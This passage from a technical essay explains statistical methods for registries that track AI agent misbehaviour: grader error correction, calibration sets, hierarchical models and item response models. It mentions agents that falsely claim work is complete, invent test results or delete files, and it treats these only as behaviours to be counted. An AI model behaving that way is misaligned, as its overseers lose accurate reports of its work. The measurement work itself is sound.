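The table shows the corrected rate when a grader flags 6% of sessions.

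| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 5.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 3.9% |

Lowering the specificity by two points, from 0.97 to 0.95, cuts the corrected rate by almost two thirds, while lowering the sensitivity by ten points changes it by only half a point. Specificity matters more because clean sessions far outnumber genuine cases. In 1,000 sessions with a true rate of 1.2%, there are about 12 genuine cases, of which the grader finds 11. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 988 clean sessions, or about 49. So about four out of five flagged sessions are clean, even though the grader is right about 95% of the time.

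Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show when uncorrected rates are too high. The tipping point is

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 will overstate the rate of any behaviour whose true rate is below 23%, which includes nearly all behaviours that would be classed as rare in a registry.

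#### How many sessions people have to label

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, which maintainers obtain by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a *calibration set*. Lee and colleagues give an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. Suppose the grader flags 60 of 1,000 sessions, and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 on a calibration set of 50 genuine cases and 200 clean sessions. The corrected rate is 3.4%, with an interval from 0% to 6.5%. Even with an unlimited number of machine-graded sessions, the interval would run from about 0% to 5.8%, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

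Labelling more clean sessions helps much more. With 2,000 clean sessions in the calibration set and the same error rates, the interval narrows to between 1.7% and 5.7%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set, with about ten cases of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling. For rare behaviours, most of that labelling will usually go to clean sessions. Curators should find the genuine cases without the grader's help, because a set of cases it had already flagged would make its sensitivity look perfect.

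#### Whether models can share a calibration set

Labelling a separate set for every model takes a lot of work. Measuring the grader's errors once and applying them to all models avoids this, but it relies on the grader's error rates staying the same across models. Lee and colleagues show that if the error rates do stay the same, the correction still works when the behaviour is more common in the calibration set than in the sessions to which it is applied. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the error rates can differ badly between models.

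Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions, with Mistral Large as one of the graders. Gemma scored 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen according to the answer key. The table shows Mistral Large's estimates of that lead.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
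| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error and still produced an interval that excluded zero. The grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any calibration error.

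*Prediction-powered inference*, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to refine them:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate in all sessions − grader's rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose people find the behaviour in 4% of a random sample of one model's sessions, and the grader flags 7% of that sample and 6% of all sessions. The sample apparently contained slightly too many suspicious sessions, so the method lowers the estimate from 4% to 3% if λ is 1, or to 3.6% if λ is 0.4. The software sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A useless grader gets a λ near 0, which makes the method safer than Rogan-Gladen when the grader is poor. But even this method overstated Gemma's lead threefold, and Fiedler advises making weaker claims when J is low rather than searching for the most favourable method.

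A grader's error rate can differ between models, which can distort comparisons in a registry. For example, a grader might have a specificity of 0.97 on a terse agent's messages and 0.94 on a chatty agent's, because it misclassifies enthusiasm as overclaiming. If it flags 6% of both agents' sessions, the true rate is 3.4% for the terse agent and zero for the chatty one. The maintainers should therefore label at least some sessions from each model before comparing models.

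Grader scores need the correction even when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo shows that statistical tests on uncorrected scores can still produce false findings, and that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is greatest when agreement is near "almost perfect". Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections automatically but does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

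### Hierarchical models

A registry with ten models, three surfaces, 50 tasks and two graders has 3,000 possible combinations, and many of them will have no records at all. Calculating a separate rate for each is hopeless, while pooling them causes the reversals described above. A *hierarchical model*, which is a statistical model and not a language model, estimates all the effects together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + model + surface + task + grader

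Here p is the probability that the behaviour is labelled as having occurred. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. Each term on the right raises or lowers the odds. If the rate through the API is 2% and the term for the chat app is 1.2 higher, the odds are about 3.3 times as high in the app, and the rate there is 6.3%.

The model is hierarchical because it treats the language models' terms as coming from a common distribution and learns from the data how widely they spread. It does the same for the tasks. A language model with few records therefore borrows information from the others, which is known as *partial pooling*. A simpler calculation that anyone can do by hand shows the effect:

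estimate = (cases + k × average rate) / (trials + k)

The average counts as k trials' worth of evidence. The number k is large if language models behave alike and small if they differ a lot. Suppose the average rate is 3% and k is 100.

| Language model | Observed | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| new release | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4.5% |
| established model | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 18.5% |

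Two cases in ten trials are weak evidence, so the adjustment moves the new release's estimated rate most of the way to the average. It hardly changes the established model's rate. Without this adjustment, the top and bottom of any ranking would be full of models with very few records.

Partial pooling can also hide a serious problem. If the new release really makes false claims 20% of the time, the estimate of 4.5% will be far too low until more records arrive. A registry should therefore show the raw counts next to the adjusted estimate, and its maintainers should use the raw counts to decide which models to test next.

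#### Applied work

Luettgau and colleagues provide software for fitting hierarchical models and recommend these models for tests with fewer than 20 data points per group. Their GAIA analysis covers 11,650 attempts by four older language models. Because most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, they used a version that gives each task its own success rate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with simpler intervals and bootstraps. On the agent test, the hierarchical model's estimate of how much reasoning helps was a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's.

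*HiBayES* recommends treating two language models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies inside the wider one. This is risky for a registry, because a model with only ten records has a very wide interval, which will contain the intervals of many other models, and the registry would call them equivalent only because it has too little data. It is safer to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and to call two models equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within that limit in either direction.

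*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The NIST paper illustrates this with two reasoning tests on which language models scored about 83% on average. On questions about tables, the models mostly gave consistent results for each question, and some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, the results varied more from one attempt to the next. The same distinction would be useful for false test claims. An agent that makes false claims in 2% of its sessions, whatever the task, may need a different remedy from one that always makes them in the same 2% of tasks. In the second case, the maintainers can look for what those tasks have in common.

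The formula above assumes that the chat app changes the odds equally for every language model and task. Wang and colleagues dropped part of that assumption when they compared apps and APIs. Their statistical model has terms for the system, the benchmark and the question, and lets the gap between the surfaces differ by benchmark. A registry would probably also need a separate surface effect for each language model, since the ranking of language models can change between surfaces.

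The maintainers can estimate the grader term only if several graders have labelled some of the same observations. If grader-m labelled only model-a and another grader only model-b, nobody could tell a strict grader from a badly behaved model. Even with overlapping labels, the term shows only that one grader flags more than another. Deciding which grader is right still requires human labels and the error rates from the previous step.

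### Item response models

A hierarchical model can include a term for every task, but it can't by itself make two unrelated sets of tasks comparable. The same limit applies to *item response models*, which come from educational testing and estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The simplest version has one number for each:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

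In the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. A registry could replace ability with a model's tendency to make false test claims, and difficulty with how strongly a task discourages them. A model would then no longer look better than another only because its tasks discouraged false claims more strongly.

Batzner and colleagues fitted this model to three datasets in Every Eval Ever.

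| Dataset | Questions | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 | 69 |
| Wordle Arena (word puzzles) | 63 | 46 |
| JudgeBench (grading other models' answers) | 350 | 55 |

They report that the Wordle Arena items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty, and suggest that GPQA may soon stop distinguishing strong models while Wordle Arena will continue to. The case study shows well what shared question-level data make possible. But because they fitted each dataset separately, the comparison between datasets is weaker than it looks. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the predictions, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Each dataset therefore has its own arbitrary zero point, and "harder" means harder for the models that took that test.

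Putting two tests on one scale requires a link between them, either a set of questions that appears in both or a group of language models that took both. Suppose model-a scores 1.0 above model-b on one test, and model-c scores 0.4 above model-b on another. If both tests measure the same ability, model-a is 0.6 above model-c, although the two never took the same test. This comparison depends on model-b, so an unannounced update to model-b between the tests would ruin it. Several linking models are safer than one, and open-weight models run on the registry's own machine are safest.

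For coding agents, the test-taker is the combination of a language model and its agent software, as the Stanford AIMS Lab explains in its textbook on AI measurement. Two runs of model-b in different coding products therefore don't form a link. The maintainers also can't replace a link with question writers' difficulty ratings. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that writers gave GPQA Diamond items and the difficulty estimated from 22 language models.

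When maintainers replace some tasks in a fixed set, they can use the tasks they keep to link the old and new versions. They hold the difficulties of the kept tasks constant and estimate those of the new tasks on the same scale, which is called fixed-parameter calibration.

Item response models are less useful for rare behaviours. If ten language models each try a task once and each has a 1.5% chance of making a false claim, about 86% of tasks will produce no false claims. Those tasks give almost no information about which language model is more prone to the behaviour. Item response models also assume that a single tendency explains the results, and there is little reason to expect an agent that invents test results to delete files as well. A registry should fit a separate item response model for each behaviour, and mainly for behaviours that occur in a substantial share of attempts.

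### A rule for publishing a figure

Each of the choices above can change a percentage without any change in a model's behaviour. A registry should therefore publish a figure only together with its filter, denominator, vocabulary version, missing share and a link to the records behind it. For the invented case, the entry could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | 1.5%, 95% interval 0.7% to 3.2% |
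| Filter | model-a in editor-agent-c 5.2, September 2026, tasks that neither invite nor forbid the behaviour |
| Denominator | 6 of 400 finished sessions with a readable log |
| Vocabulary version | false claim of completion, version 2 |
| Missing share | 20 of 420 finished sessions (4.8%) had no log |
| Labels | human reviewers, no correction for errors |
| Records | saved search, fixed to the registry's contents on 1 November 2026 |

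Readers can use the share of missing sessions to work out how far off the rate could be. Depending on what happened in the 20 missing sessions, the rate could be between 1.4% and 6.2%. The upper limit is above that of the statistical interval, so finding the missing logs would be more useful here than collecting another hundred sessions.

If a model graded the sessions, the entry should also give the flagged rate before correction, the grader's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and the size of the calibration set. Fiedler also recommends stating whether the compared models shared that set. If the entry reports an average over surfaces, it should give the weights.

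The link should open the list of observations, including the uneventful ones, as it stood when the registry published the figure. The results of a live search would change as records were corrected, and readers couldn't tell whether a discrepancy came from a mistake in the original calculation or a later change in the data. If a retraction changes the result, the maintainers can correct the figure as they would a record, by publishing a new version linked to the old one.

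When the denominator is unknown, the registry shouldn't show a percentage. It can instead show a count, such as "40 reports of false test claims, from an unknown number of sessions". This is less striking than a rate, but it is accurate, and readers can still open the 40 reports.
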